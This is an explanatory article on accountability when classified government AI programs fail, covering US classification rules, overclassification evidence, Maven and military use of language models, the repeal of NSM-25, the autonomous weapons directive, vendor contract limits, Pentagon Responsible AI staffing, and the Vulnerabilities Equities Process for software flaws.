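# Classified government AI programs and accountability when they fail

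## How official secrecy works and what it changes after an accident

Classified government AI programs are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that military and intelligence agencies build, buy or use out of public view. Like any software, they can fail, and they can hurt people who never knew they existed. When a civilian product fails, a fairly settled sequence follows, which engineers call incident response. Someone detects and reports the fault, the people in charge contain the damage and warn others at risk, investigators work out the cause, the injured seek compensation, and the maker corrects the product. In a classified program, some of these steps happen in secret and some may not happen at all. The accountability gap is the difference between what follows a secret failure and what would follow if the same failure were public. AI adds to the difficulty because the systems are hard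 to interpret and the institutions that use them are closed to view, a combination the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box". But much of the gap is older than AI and comes from the ordinary rules of official secrecy.

### One software problem, in the open and in secret

PHP is a popular programming language for running websites. When a security researcher finds a serious flaw in open software like PHP, they usually report it privately to the developers, who write a fix, release it to everyone and publish a notice that describes the flaw and tells users to update. Site owners who cannot update immediately can take the vulnerable part of a site offline until they do. Outsiders can follow the detection, report, containment, warning, correction and a fair amount of the investigation. Compensation is the weak step, because PHP is free and comes without a warranty, but a business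 that lost money could at least find out what had happened.

In November 2026 a classified communications network went down at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the outage to efforts to patch PHP. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the news that the network seemed to be working again to unnamed people, described only as familiar with the matter. Outsiders cannot tell from this who depended on the network or whether its loss hurt anyone.

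The comparison is a little unfair to the NSA, because an outage on an internal network is mostly the agency's own problem, and Clayton did acknowledge it. Still, it suggests that the steps most at risk after an accident are the ones that involve outsiders: warning them, letting them investigate and compensating them. An agency has every reason to detect, contain and correct a fault even when nobody outside is watching, because it wants its systems to work.

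### What classification is

Classification is the legal marking of information so that only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. The American rules come from an executive order, a directive that a president issues to the executive branch without a vote in Congress. Barack Obama signed the current one, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009, and the full text is on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page. The order has survived at least one long attempt to rewrite it. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises the classification system for the president. Its *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* confirmed in August 2026 that the order was still in force.

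An official can classify information only if four conditions hold: the official has written authority to classify; the government owns or controls the information; the information falls into one of eight listed categories; and the official has reason to expect that disclosure would damage national security, and can describe the damage. The level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information should leave it unclassified.

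After an accident, the categories of information that can be classified matter more than the levels of classification. These categories include weapons systems, military operations, intelligence activities, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems that bear on national security. An honest account of how a secret AI system failed nearly always describes a vulnerability, so an agency can classify the record of its own accident without abusing the rules.

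Information is often classified without anyone making a new decision to classify it. Anyone who copies or summarizes classified material must carry its markings forward, which the order calls derivative classification, so an incident report that draws on a Secret manual is marked Secret too. Agencies reported only 1,661 people with authority to make original classification decisions in fiscal year 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The last government-wide count, from 2017, was 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

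To read that report, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that he or she is eligible for access), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A need to know means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person's official work requires this particular information. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who maintains a similar model at another agency therefore has no automatic right to learn how the first one failed.

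Special access programs are classified programs with tighter limits on access than their classification level alone requires. Normally, only the president and a few senior officials, such as the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules will not protect it. An agency head may limit ISOO's access to such a program to its director and one colleague, or in extreme cases to the director alone. Covert action is a type of operation rather than a classification marking. In a covert action, the government acts abroad and intends its role to stay hidden or unacknowledged.

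### The rule against hiding mistakes

Section 1.7 of the order ought to stop an agency from burying its failures. Officials may not classify information, or keep it classified, to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", or to spare a person or an agency embarrassment. The rule goes back at least to Ronald Reagan's order of April 1982, where the wording is almost identical. (An online copy bears the title *Executive Order 12352 re Classifications of National Security Information* (1982), apparently a slip for 12356.)

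The problem is that this rule depends on motive. An official who finds a failure embarrassing, but also sincerely believes that describing it would help an adversary, has not obviously broken the rule by keeping it secret. In a secret weapons or intelligence program, both will often be true.

ISOO and the agencies themselves enforce the classification rules. ISOO's director can inspect an agency and reports any violation to the agency's head, or to the senior official who runs its classification program, for correction. The correction can include declassifying the information. Sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal, and on paper they apply to people who wrongly classify information as well as to people who leak it. Employees with access can challenge a marking and appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice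 departments, the Archives and the offices of the president's two senior intelligence and security advisers. An agency head who loses an appeal can take it to the president, and the information stays secret in the meantime. A person injured in the accident has no role in this process, because the order creates no right enforceable in court.

The published figures suggest that the rule in section 1.7 has seldom mattered. In fiscal year 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office carried out five inspections, four of them at agencies that mainly use information classified by others. Its inspectors read 161 classified documents and found errors in 34% of them, but the most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure reflects clerical care more than concealment. They also reviewed nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify, and eight did not meet the requirements. At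 one agency, the training for derivative classifiers left out required material on section 1.7. The appeals panel decided only one challenge from an insider, who worked at the NSA, and upheld the agency's classification but required more precise markings. None of these checks would be likely to uncover a bad motive, because an inspector can't tell from a document whether its author classified it to avoid embarrassment.

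### Three causes of silence

Officials may stay silent after an accident because information is classified, because of legal exposure, or because they refuse to acknowledge the operation. These causes work differently, but people who complain about the silence tend to treat them as one.

Classification mainly stops people who know of a danger from warning those exposed to it, most of whom lack clearances. The order addresses this problem by letting an agency head disclose classified information to people otherwise ineligible to see it, when there is an imminent threat to life or in defense of the homeland. The procedures must keep both the information disclosed and the number of recipients to a minimum, and the information remains classified after they receive it. This exception might work for privately warning one hospital, but it is poorly suited to a flaw that affects everyone who runs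 a certain piece of software.

Legal exposure blocks compensation and keeps officials and contractors quiet, because anything they admit may be used as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution. Car manufacturers stay quiet for the same reason, and officials and contractors would do so even if nothing were classified. Secrecy can make the problem worse, because the government may also invoke the state secrets privilege, its power to withhold evidence from a court on security grounds.

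Refusing to acknowledge an operation prevents any investigation of it, or at least any public one. When the existence of records is itself classified, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has them, and it can then hardly announce an inquiry into how the operation went wrong. Officials may keep refusing to discuss an operation even after newspapers report it, because under the order a leak does not declassify anything. They may also have a diplomatic reason, since a foreign government may find it easier to overlook an operation that nobody has admitted.

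Declassification, the remedy reformers usually propose, deals with only one of the three. If an agency declassified and published the full accident report, people at risk could read it and protect themselves, but the lawyers would be more nervous than before, and the government could still decline to say whose operation it was if the report left that out. Unclassified records are not necessarily public either. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed a law that would let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", a broad class of sensitive but unclassified records, from public-access requests, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

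### The case for secrecy

Defenders of secrecy, some of whom are also reformers, have a good case. Jennifer Sims, a former State Department intelligence official, made it at a November 2025 panel transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Overcoming a Culture of Secrecy* (2025). Sims argued that agencies have to protect their sources and methods because lives depend on them. They also have to protect military plans, the weak points of troops in the field and the supply chains for weapons, and diplomats cannot negotiate once the other side knows their bottom line. In July 2026, after President Trump said that his appointee Bill Pulte could declassify "whatever" he wanted, a former official told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, that careless declassification could mean "blowing up cyber exploits, putting foreign relationships at risk, or getting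 people killed".

This argument is stronger after an accident. A published report on an airliner crash helps every airline, and almost nobody would use it to cause another crash. But if the report explains why a targeting system mistook one object for another, it also helps an enemy who wants to cause the same mistake again. A website owner can fix a flaw in PHP by installing an update, but a weakness in a trained model may take far longer to remove, and adversaries can use the published findings until then. This seems a good reason to withhold technical details until the weakness is fixed, but it gives little reason to hide the accident itself from the people it hurt, unless admitting the operation would be dangerous.

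### The evidence of overclassification

The officials who run the system say it keeps far too much secret. Mark Angelson chairs the Public Interest Declassification Board, a nine-member body that Congress created in 2000 to advise on what the government should release. At the Council on Foreign Relations panel, he described the working rule since the 1940s as "when in doubt, classify", the reverse of what the order requires. Ezra Cohen, a vice chair of the Board and a former Pentagon intelligence chief, said new employees learn informally to mark everything Secret and move on, and admitted he had done it himself. He added that officials use the standard justifications for information that does not meet them, and that there is "no way to check it". Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, argued in early 2023 that overclassification undermines both security and democratic goals,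 according to Unredacted's *Public Interest Declassification Board Meets at LBJ Library* (2023).

Numbers are harder to find. ISOO stopped publishing government-wide totals after 2017 because the agencies' data were so poor, and its director told the same panel that there is currently no way to collect them. The best indirect evidence comes from appeals. Members of the public can request a review of a particular record and eventually appeal to ISCAP, the panel that also hears insiders' challenges. In fiscal year 2024, ISCAP decided 14 such appeals covering 33 documents and released all or part of 26. The Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* includes an older official tally, in which the panel released more information from 64% of 1,195 documents. People presumably appeal where they expect to win, so neither figure is an estimate for classified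 records in general. Still, a panel made up largely of national security officials disagreed most of the time with agencies that had refused to release this material.

The panel also had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadline to answer. At 14 decisions a year, deciding them all would take about 85 years, although the panel also closes a few dozen appeals a year on procedural grounds. That month, the Information Security Oversight Office issued new procedures that allow the panel to send neglected cases back to the agencies and settle similar ones together.

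None of these figures isolates accident records, and there seems to be no public count of those. The closest test case is the Public Interest Declassification Board's campaign to release records on the September 11 attacks, a government failure that was fully investigated. The commission that investigated the attacks wanted its records made public. More than two decades later, the Board complained in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) that two important sets were still secret: a 7,000-word summary of what presidential intelligence briefings had contained about al-Qaeda, and seventeen transcripts of interviews with the president, the vice president and other senior figures and experts. The Board can only make recommendations, and by its other vice chair's account it has worked for years without a budget. It wrote to President Trump in June 2026 and was still pressing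 its case on September 1, in *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026). Soon afterwards it announced the release of long-sought 9/11 records, about 22 years after the commission had finished its work.

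## Classified AI programs: what is public and which rules apply

Outsiders often don't know that a classified AI system exists, so they can hardly ask for the records when it fails. The long argument over the September 11 records was about details, because everyone knew the attacks had happened. Public knowledge of classified AI comes partly from audits, contracts and official announcements, which are fairly reliable, and partly from leaks to reporters, which are harder to check.

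### The public record

The best-documented system is Maven. The Department of Defense (which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) started it in 2017 as a pilot project with Palantir, Google and other companies to search drone footage and satellite images for people and objects of interest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, published an audit titled *Artificial Intelligence* on October 14, 2026. According to the audit, Maven automatically identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

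Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, found that the military had used Maven's tools to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. Maven has since expanded to phone location, social media and radar data. It also produced the Maven Smart System, which combines the military's data and helps the Army choose potential targets. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on that system through 2029.

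The Pentagon also uses general-purpose language models, the kind behind public chatbots. In July 2025 it chose OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to build prototype agents for a range of missions. Toh and Ayoub report that by March 2026 the Pentagon had certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for its classified systems.

A certification shows that a model may run on a classified system, but public information about how people then use it comes mostly from press reports. Reporters have linked Claude to the US attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June 2026, repeated reports that Claude helped with 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. US forces also struck a girls' school by mistake in that war. In the statement NOTUS printed, a Pentagon official discussed only general policy and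 did not mention Claude.

The number of systems is uncertain. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Toh and Ayoub cite an estimate, based only on unclassified spending, of more than 800 projects in 2023. The two figures probably measure different things, and outsiders cannot reconcile them because the military keeps its AI inventories secret.

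Much of the public evidence of failure comes from tests. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's tools correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% of the time in snow, while soldiers managed 84%. In a 2021 Air Force test, a target recognition system detected only 25% of missile threats because the footage came from a different angle than its training data. These results are old for AI and are weak evidence of how accurate today's systems are, but they illustrate a common type of failure, in which conditions differ from the training data.

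The Brennan Center report also describes an older case of a secret program wronging an individual. SKYNET, a US intelligence program, searched phone records from Pakistan for suspected terrorists and flagged a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because his job regularly took him to areas where terrorists were active. The government put him on a watch list, and the public found out through leaked documents rather than an official notice.

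### The 2024 rules and their repeal

From October 2024 to June 2026, the main rules for classified AI came from President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 (NSM-25) and its accompanying framework. They applied to AI in national security systems, the government computer systems used for intelligence, military or classified work. The framework set out concrete steps to protect people's rights and banned certain uses, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Agencies also had to keep an annual inventory of "high-impact" uses, which could seriously affect rights or safety.

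Toh and Ayoub thought the rules were inadequate even while they were in force. For example, the ban on using AI to infer a person's emotional state allowed exceptions for any "lawful and justified reason". AI oversight officials wrote annual reports, but agencies had to publish these only to the "greatest extent practicable". Agencies did not have to give their inventories to Congress or the public. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, also noted that publication was not required, and suggested unclassified summaries. Still, the inventories would at least have given an inspector investigating an accident a list of risky systems to start from.

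President Trump revoked these rules on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which evidently includes the framework. This ended the bans, the high-impact category and the inventory requirement. The new memorandum prohibits agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance, and it orders common methods for testing AI, "at appropriate classification levels".

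The administration argues that earlier rules imposed "undue bureaucracy" and kept the best models from the people who needed them. Such delays can do real harm, since a soldier can also die because a useful tool arrived two years late. But the memorandum left much of the replacement policy for later. It gave officials 90 days, until early September, to issue a policy for AI in national security systems, update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and produce a classified annex. It is unclear whether they met the deadline, and the annex would be secret in any case.

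The memorandum defines "AI incident response", but the public text never uses the term again. It means preparing for, detecting, analyzing, fixing and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", whether caused by a malfunction or an attack. An agency would want to take these steps anyway, and the definition doesn't include warning or compensating people outside the agency. It also covers only what happens to the AI system, so if a model mislabels a house as a barracks while performing as well as it always has, the error might not count as an incident.

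### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, updates a policy that has lasted through several administrations. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version stays in force until the Pentagon issues the update that Trump ordered.

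Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. With a semiautonomous weapon, the operator chooses the targets. The directive allows both. Before development of an autonomous weapon begins, senior officials must check that its design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before it is fielded, senior officials must also check that troops can use it lawfully.

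How much human involvement the directive requires depends on what "appropriate" means. The Congressional Research Service, whose reading Toh and Ayoub quote, takes the phrase to mean human involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used, which doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The Pentagon official who replied to NOTUS said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's own definition, unless switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop.

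Outsiders can't easily tell how often the senior review happens. The Pentagon disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had ever needed one, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true. Officials can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive doesn't define. Since 2025, Congress has required the department to report these waivers to the defense committees. According to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the notice is due within 30 days, must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, and may be partly classified. This is a modest improvement, but it doesn't cover accidents.

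The 2023 update also loosened some of the wording on failures. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" that systems were robust enough to minimize unintended attacks, while the 2023 version requires testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that they are. Toh and Ayoub point out that the directive does not settle whether the operator, the commander or the company that wrote the software is accountable when a weapon causes unlawful harm. The Pentagon's procedure for investigating civilian casualties doesn't address the role of AI.

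Maven shows another gap in the rules. NSM-25 seems to have covered software that identifies targets, and Directive 3000.09 applied once the same software could also strike them. With NSM-25 gone, the laws of war and the general principles of the June memorandum still govern a program that recommends targets but does not fire, but it has no detailed public rules written for it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

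### Exemptions from the civilian rules

Civilian agencies follow guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. The current version is memorandum M-25-21. In his memorandum, Trump cites it as an example of the rules for "non-national security systems" and asks for consistency with it only "to the extent appropriate". The Department of Defense is also exempt from having to submit an inventory of its AI uses, according to a GAO comparison of how agencies use generative AI. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, which also do national security work, do publish information about some of their systems, according to Patel.

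National security systems need not have weaker rules than other federal systems. In cybersecurity, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets security requirements for them that "are equivalent to or exceed" those for other federal systems. For AI governance, the White House did not ask for rules at least as strict as those for other federal systems.

Europe makes similar exceptions. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and armies therefore still has to follow the Act when it sells to hospitals. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a human rights treaty that countries outside Europe can also join, excludes matters of national defense. Governments also don't have to apply it to activities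 that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law.

There are decent reasons for these exemptions. An enemy could use a public inventory to choose which systems to attack, and EU countries have always kept national security as their own responsibility. The exemptions' weakness is that they depend on a system's purpose, not on how much harm it can do. The same image recognition model might be subject to strict reporting duties when it is used to read X-rays and to none when it is used to pick targets.

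### The double black box

Deeks, a former White House lawyer, set out the idea in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* and then in a 2025 book. The first box is the closed world of national security, and the second is the AI model, whose reasoning even its programmers generally can't follow. Deeks does not assume bad intentions. Officials who work in secret are as prone to sloppiness and groupthink as anyone else, but fewer people can catch their mistakes.

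An analyst who uses the system sees its recommendation but not how the model arrived at it. The agency's lawyers then have to decide whether an operation is legal, and may need to know what data the model learned from to do so. In a review of the book, Patel explains that lawyers will struggle to trace this data, especially when a private contractor trained the model.

Members of Congress may not know why an AI weapon failed, how autonomous it was or whether it played a part in killing civilians. They may not even know that intelligence officials used AI to write a report that Congress relied on. Without this information, they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also not be eager to find out, since both parties largely agree that the country needs AI to compete with China. Courts mostly defer to the executive branch on national security and seldom examine how it conducts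 a war.

A classified failure is harder to investigate when it involves an AI model, because there may be nobody who knows why the model produced its output. Suppose a strike hits the wrong building because an analyst misread a photograph. An investigator with the right clearance can interview the analyst, look at the photograph and probably work out what went wrong. If the analyst instead accepted a label from a model, the analyst can tell the investigator that the model was confident, and perhaps that it had usually been right before. To go further, the investigator needs more than a clearance: the version of the model that was running, the data it was trained on and someone able to test it.

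This also makes it harder to assign blame, because each person involved has a fair excuse. The analyst trusted an approved tool, the commander trusted the analyst, and the developer never intended the tool for blurry images taken at dusk.

In one respect, though, a model is easier to investigate than a person. If the agency saved the model and the exact inputs before the accident, investigators could rerun the decision many times, changing one detail at a time, which they can't do with a human analyst. This wouldn't fully explain the model's reasoning, but it might show what triggered the error.

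### What the vendor can see and control

Toh and Ayoub argue that proprietary AI makes the contractor a third black box. Public databases list military AI contracts with little information about their purpose, and they omit classified contracts. The government also sometimes removes entries. Between 2024 and 2025, the Pentagon took down entries for drone and satellite surveillance contracts and for an intelligence-sharing system.

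The Pentagon may also have trouble inspecting its own software. An Army memo warned that a system built by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others was vulnerable to insider threats, outside attacks and data leaks. The memo attributed the problem to the system's "black box" nature, which kept the Army from controlling what users could see and do. The Army says it fixed the problems immediately.

When a company offers a model over the internet, it can usually log requests, look for misuse, install fixes and cut off a customer. On a classified network, the company's employees must have clearances and a need to know like everyone else, so most of them can't read what users ask or what the model answers. The company may not even learn that a serious failure has occurred. To explain one, investigators would need to combine what the company knows about the model's training and its own test results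 with what the government knows about how its people used the model and what happened afterwards.

The June 2026 memorandum further limits the vendor's control. Agencies must make sure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the military from a supplier switching off its equipment in the middle of a battle. But it also means that a company that discovers a dangerous flaw must persuade the government before it can disable its model on a classified network.

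That leaves the contract as the vendor's main form of control. AI companies publish policies that forbid certain uses of their models, and they can write similar limits into an agreement with the government. In early 2026, after the reports that US forces had used Claude in Venezuela, Anthropic and the Pentagon reached a standoff over whether the company could bar the military from using the model to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or operate autonomous weapons.

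The Pentagon held that it should be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It had written this into its AI strategy in January, and GAO's auditors note that the strategy made it part of the meaning of "Responsible AI". On this view, the law and the chain of command decide what soldiers may do, and a private company should not add rules that nobody voted for. The case for Anthropic's limits is that the law leaves the military a lot of discretion. Toh and Ayoub argue that using AI to collect and analyze Americans' personal data on a large scale conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and that automating lethal targeting without enough human oversight may violate the laws of war. If the rules for classified AI are vague or secret, a contract may contain the only clear written limits.

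The White House took the Pentagon's side. Its June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), took this to mean companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, which they report to two White House advisers and not to Congress.

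Contract terms were probably never going to be a strong safeguard. A company that can't see how the military uses its model can't tell whether the military is keeping its promises, and in this case the dispute followed press reports. Patel doubts that technology companies will restrain the government, because they are among the loudest advocates of military AI. A company has most of its influence before it signs, when it can still refuse, but even then an agency with several suppliers can go to another one. The Pentagon doesn't seem to be studying its own contracts closely. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) reports that the Department of Defense was among the agencies with no requirement to collect lessons from past AI purchases, including lessons about data rights and testing.

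### The Pentagon's Responsible AI office

If neither outsiders nor vendors can see how classified AI is used, oversight depends largely on the Pentagon itself. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is mainly responsible for AI policy across the department. One of its divisions handles Responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Officials told GAO that this division was supposed to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, but the push for speed may conflict with the need for rigor.

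GAO's October 2026 audit found that the office had problems with coordination and staffing. As of February 2026, it had filled three of its ten authorized Responsible AI positions. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the same figure. The department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI had 64 lines of work and left most of the execution to the military services and defense agencies, so the central office had to depend on their cooperation.

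The council meant to organize that cooperation did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the audit. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work on the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other parts of the department were doing. The council has since met again but still has no charter. GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles and how often it meets, and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations.

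The DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found in November 2024 that the Pentagon's AI implementation plan and the policy setting out the role of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) were still drafts in June 2024. In August 2025, the department moved the CDAO down a level, so it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy defense secretary.

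Toh and Ayoub report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also halved the staff of the office that oversees independent testing of major weapons and ended its contractor support. The office is responsible for 268 systems, some of which rely heavily on AI.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases, respondents said that none of the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In three, they weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Ten selected projects can't represent all 378, but the answers about monitoring are worrying because incident response starts with detection, which an agency can do in complete secrecy.

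## Deciding whether to keep a software flaw secret: the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Sometimes an agency knows about a danger to the public before anyone has been hurt. When the NSA finds a flaw in a commercial operating system, it can tell the company so the company can fix it for everyone, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into a foreign government's computers. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which agencies with competing interests, or "equities", review newly found flaws together.

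The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) covers zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker does not know about and has not patched. Code that takes advantage of one is called an exploit. The government uses the VEP to decide whether to warn about a flaw before there is an incident. Most of the VEP's rules are public.

### From a secret policy to a public charter

The first version of the process, a 2010 US government policy titled *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities*, was classified Secret. It required agencies to put new flaws through a joint review before telling anyone outside the government about them. A board of senior officials would settle disagreements by majority vote. The NSA's defensive branch kept the records and was instructed to stay neutral. Agencies did not have to submit flaws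 discovered before the policy took effect, but they were supposed to volunteer any that looked especially dangerous.

For about three years the policy hardly operated. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told the journalist Kim Zetter that only the NSA was reviewing the software flaws it knew about, and that it did so internally without bringing them to the White House. According to Zetter (2025), in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023*, the public learned of the process in 2014, after researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use to encrypt traffic. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that the government had a formal process "biased toward responsibly disclosing"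 such flaws. It did not mention the years in which agencies had not followed the process.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to see the policy, and the government released redacted copies in 2015 and 2016. Civil liberties groups complained that only government agencies took part and nobody on the board represented the public. The pressure grew after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes the new charter as a response to that pressure.

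The current charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (November 15, 2017), puts the White House's National Security Council in charge and gives priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity. Agencies should disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The charter is executive policy, so a president can rewrite it without asking Congress. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher and former government cybersecurity strategist, told Zetter that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default and keeping flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them.

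### One flaw's path through the charter

Suppose an NSA analyst finds a way to take over a common brand of office router. The flaw is newly discovered and not publicly known, so it meets the charter's threshold for review. The NSA sends a description to the VEP's secretariat and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. Within one business day, the secretariat notifies the agencies on the Equities Review Board. Members such as the CIA and the Department of Defense may want to use the flaw, while others, such as the departments of Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, will mostly want the router fixed.

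Agencies with a stake then have five business days to agree or object. If the Department of Commerce objects because thousands of small businesses own the router, it has seven business days to discuss the objection with the NSA and the secretariat. If they still disagree, the board considers the case and votes if it can't reach a consensus. More than two weeks may have passed by then. An agency that loses the vote can appeal through the National Security Council.

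If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the NSA should normally tell the manufacturer within seven business days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the case every year until it decides to disclose, the flaw becomes public, or the flaw is fixed some other way. If officials learn that criminals or a foreign government are already exploiting the flaw, they must alert the secretariat, and the board's members then have a shorter deadline of one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

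The board can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy. According to Zetter, it can share information with selected organizations only, limit how agencies use the flaw, or let the manufacturer find out by "indirect means", which the policy does not explain.

This is quick for a government committee, and the yearly review is a good idea because a flaw in an obscure product becomes more dangerous if hospitals start buying the product. But the router's owners never learn that the flaw was discussed. If criminals use the same flaw to break in two years later, the owners will have no way to find out that a board in Washington knew about it and voted to keep it secret.

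### The questions in Annex B

Annex B of the charter lists what the board should consider. The longest part, on defense, covers how widely people use the product, how much they rely on its security, what an attacker would need to exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow. The board also has to judge how likely someone else is to find the flaw and whether users could protect themselves without a patch.

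The board weighs this against the flaw's value to spies, soldiers and the police. It asks whether the flaw gives access to important targets, whether the agencies could get the same information another way, and whether disclosure would expose their sources or methods. It also considers what would happen to the government's relations with industry and with other countries if it came out that the government had known about the flaw.

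The annex gives no weights, and they would be hard to set. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that even Microsoft has trouble judging the risk of many flaws. The company may know how many of its own customers use a piece of code, but other firms build the same code into medical devices and banking machines.

Since 2017, it has become much harder to judge whether enough people will install a patch to make up for what attackers learn from it. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then target anyone who hasn't updated. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites data in which the average gap between disclosure and exploitation is less than a day. The median time to fix a flaw in the government's catalog of flaws known to be under attack has risen from 32 to 43 days. These figures describe flaws that attackers chose to use, so they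 overstate the danger of disclosing a typical one. Still, disclosure can leave slow organizations exposed for weeks, and a board that wants to keep a flaw secret can argue this in good faith.

### Where accountability leaks out

Annex C, which sets out exceptions to the process, is classified, so outsiders can know only some of what is exempt from review.

The best-known exception covers flaws bought under nondisclosure agreements. Agencies buy some of their exploits, and a seller who hopes to sell the same flaw to other customers will insist on such an agreement. According to Zetter, these flaws are exempt from review, as are flaws that a foreign government shares under a similar understanding. The result is perverse because a flaw that several buyers already hold is more dangerous to the public than one that only the NSA knows about, yet is more likely to skip the review.

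Agencies must still report exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have excluded. The U.S. Code's *Annual reports on certain cyber vulnerabilities procured by intelligence community*, added in March 2022, also requires yearly reports to Congress that describe each flaw bought through a foreign company, including its price, seller, country of origin and expected use. The reports must also identify sellers whose other customers have hacked journalists or dissidents. This information could help Congress decide whom the agencies should buy from, but nobody has to reconsider whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw.

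The NSA's role as secretariat is another weakness. The agency probably has as much to gain as any other from keeping flaws secret, and it also circulates the submissions and maintains the files. It may well do this work scrupulously, but anyone checking how the board reached a decision would have to start with records kept by an interested party.

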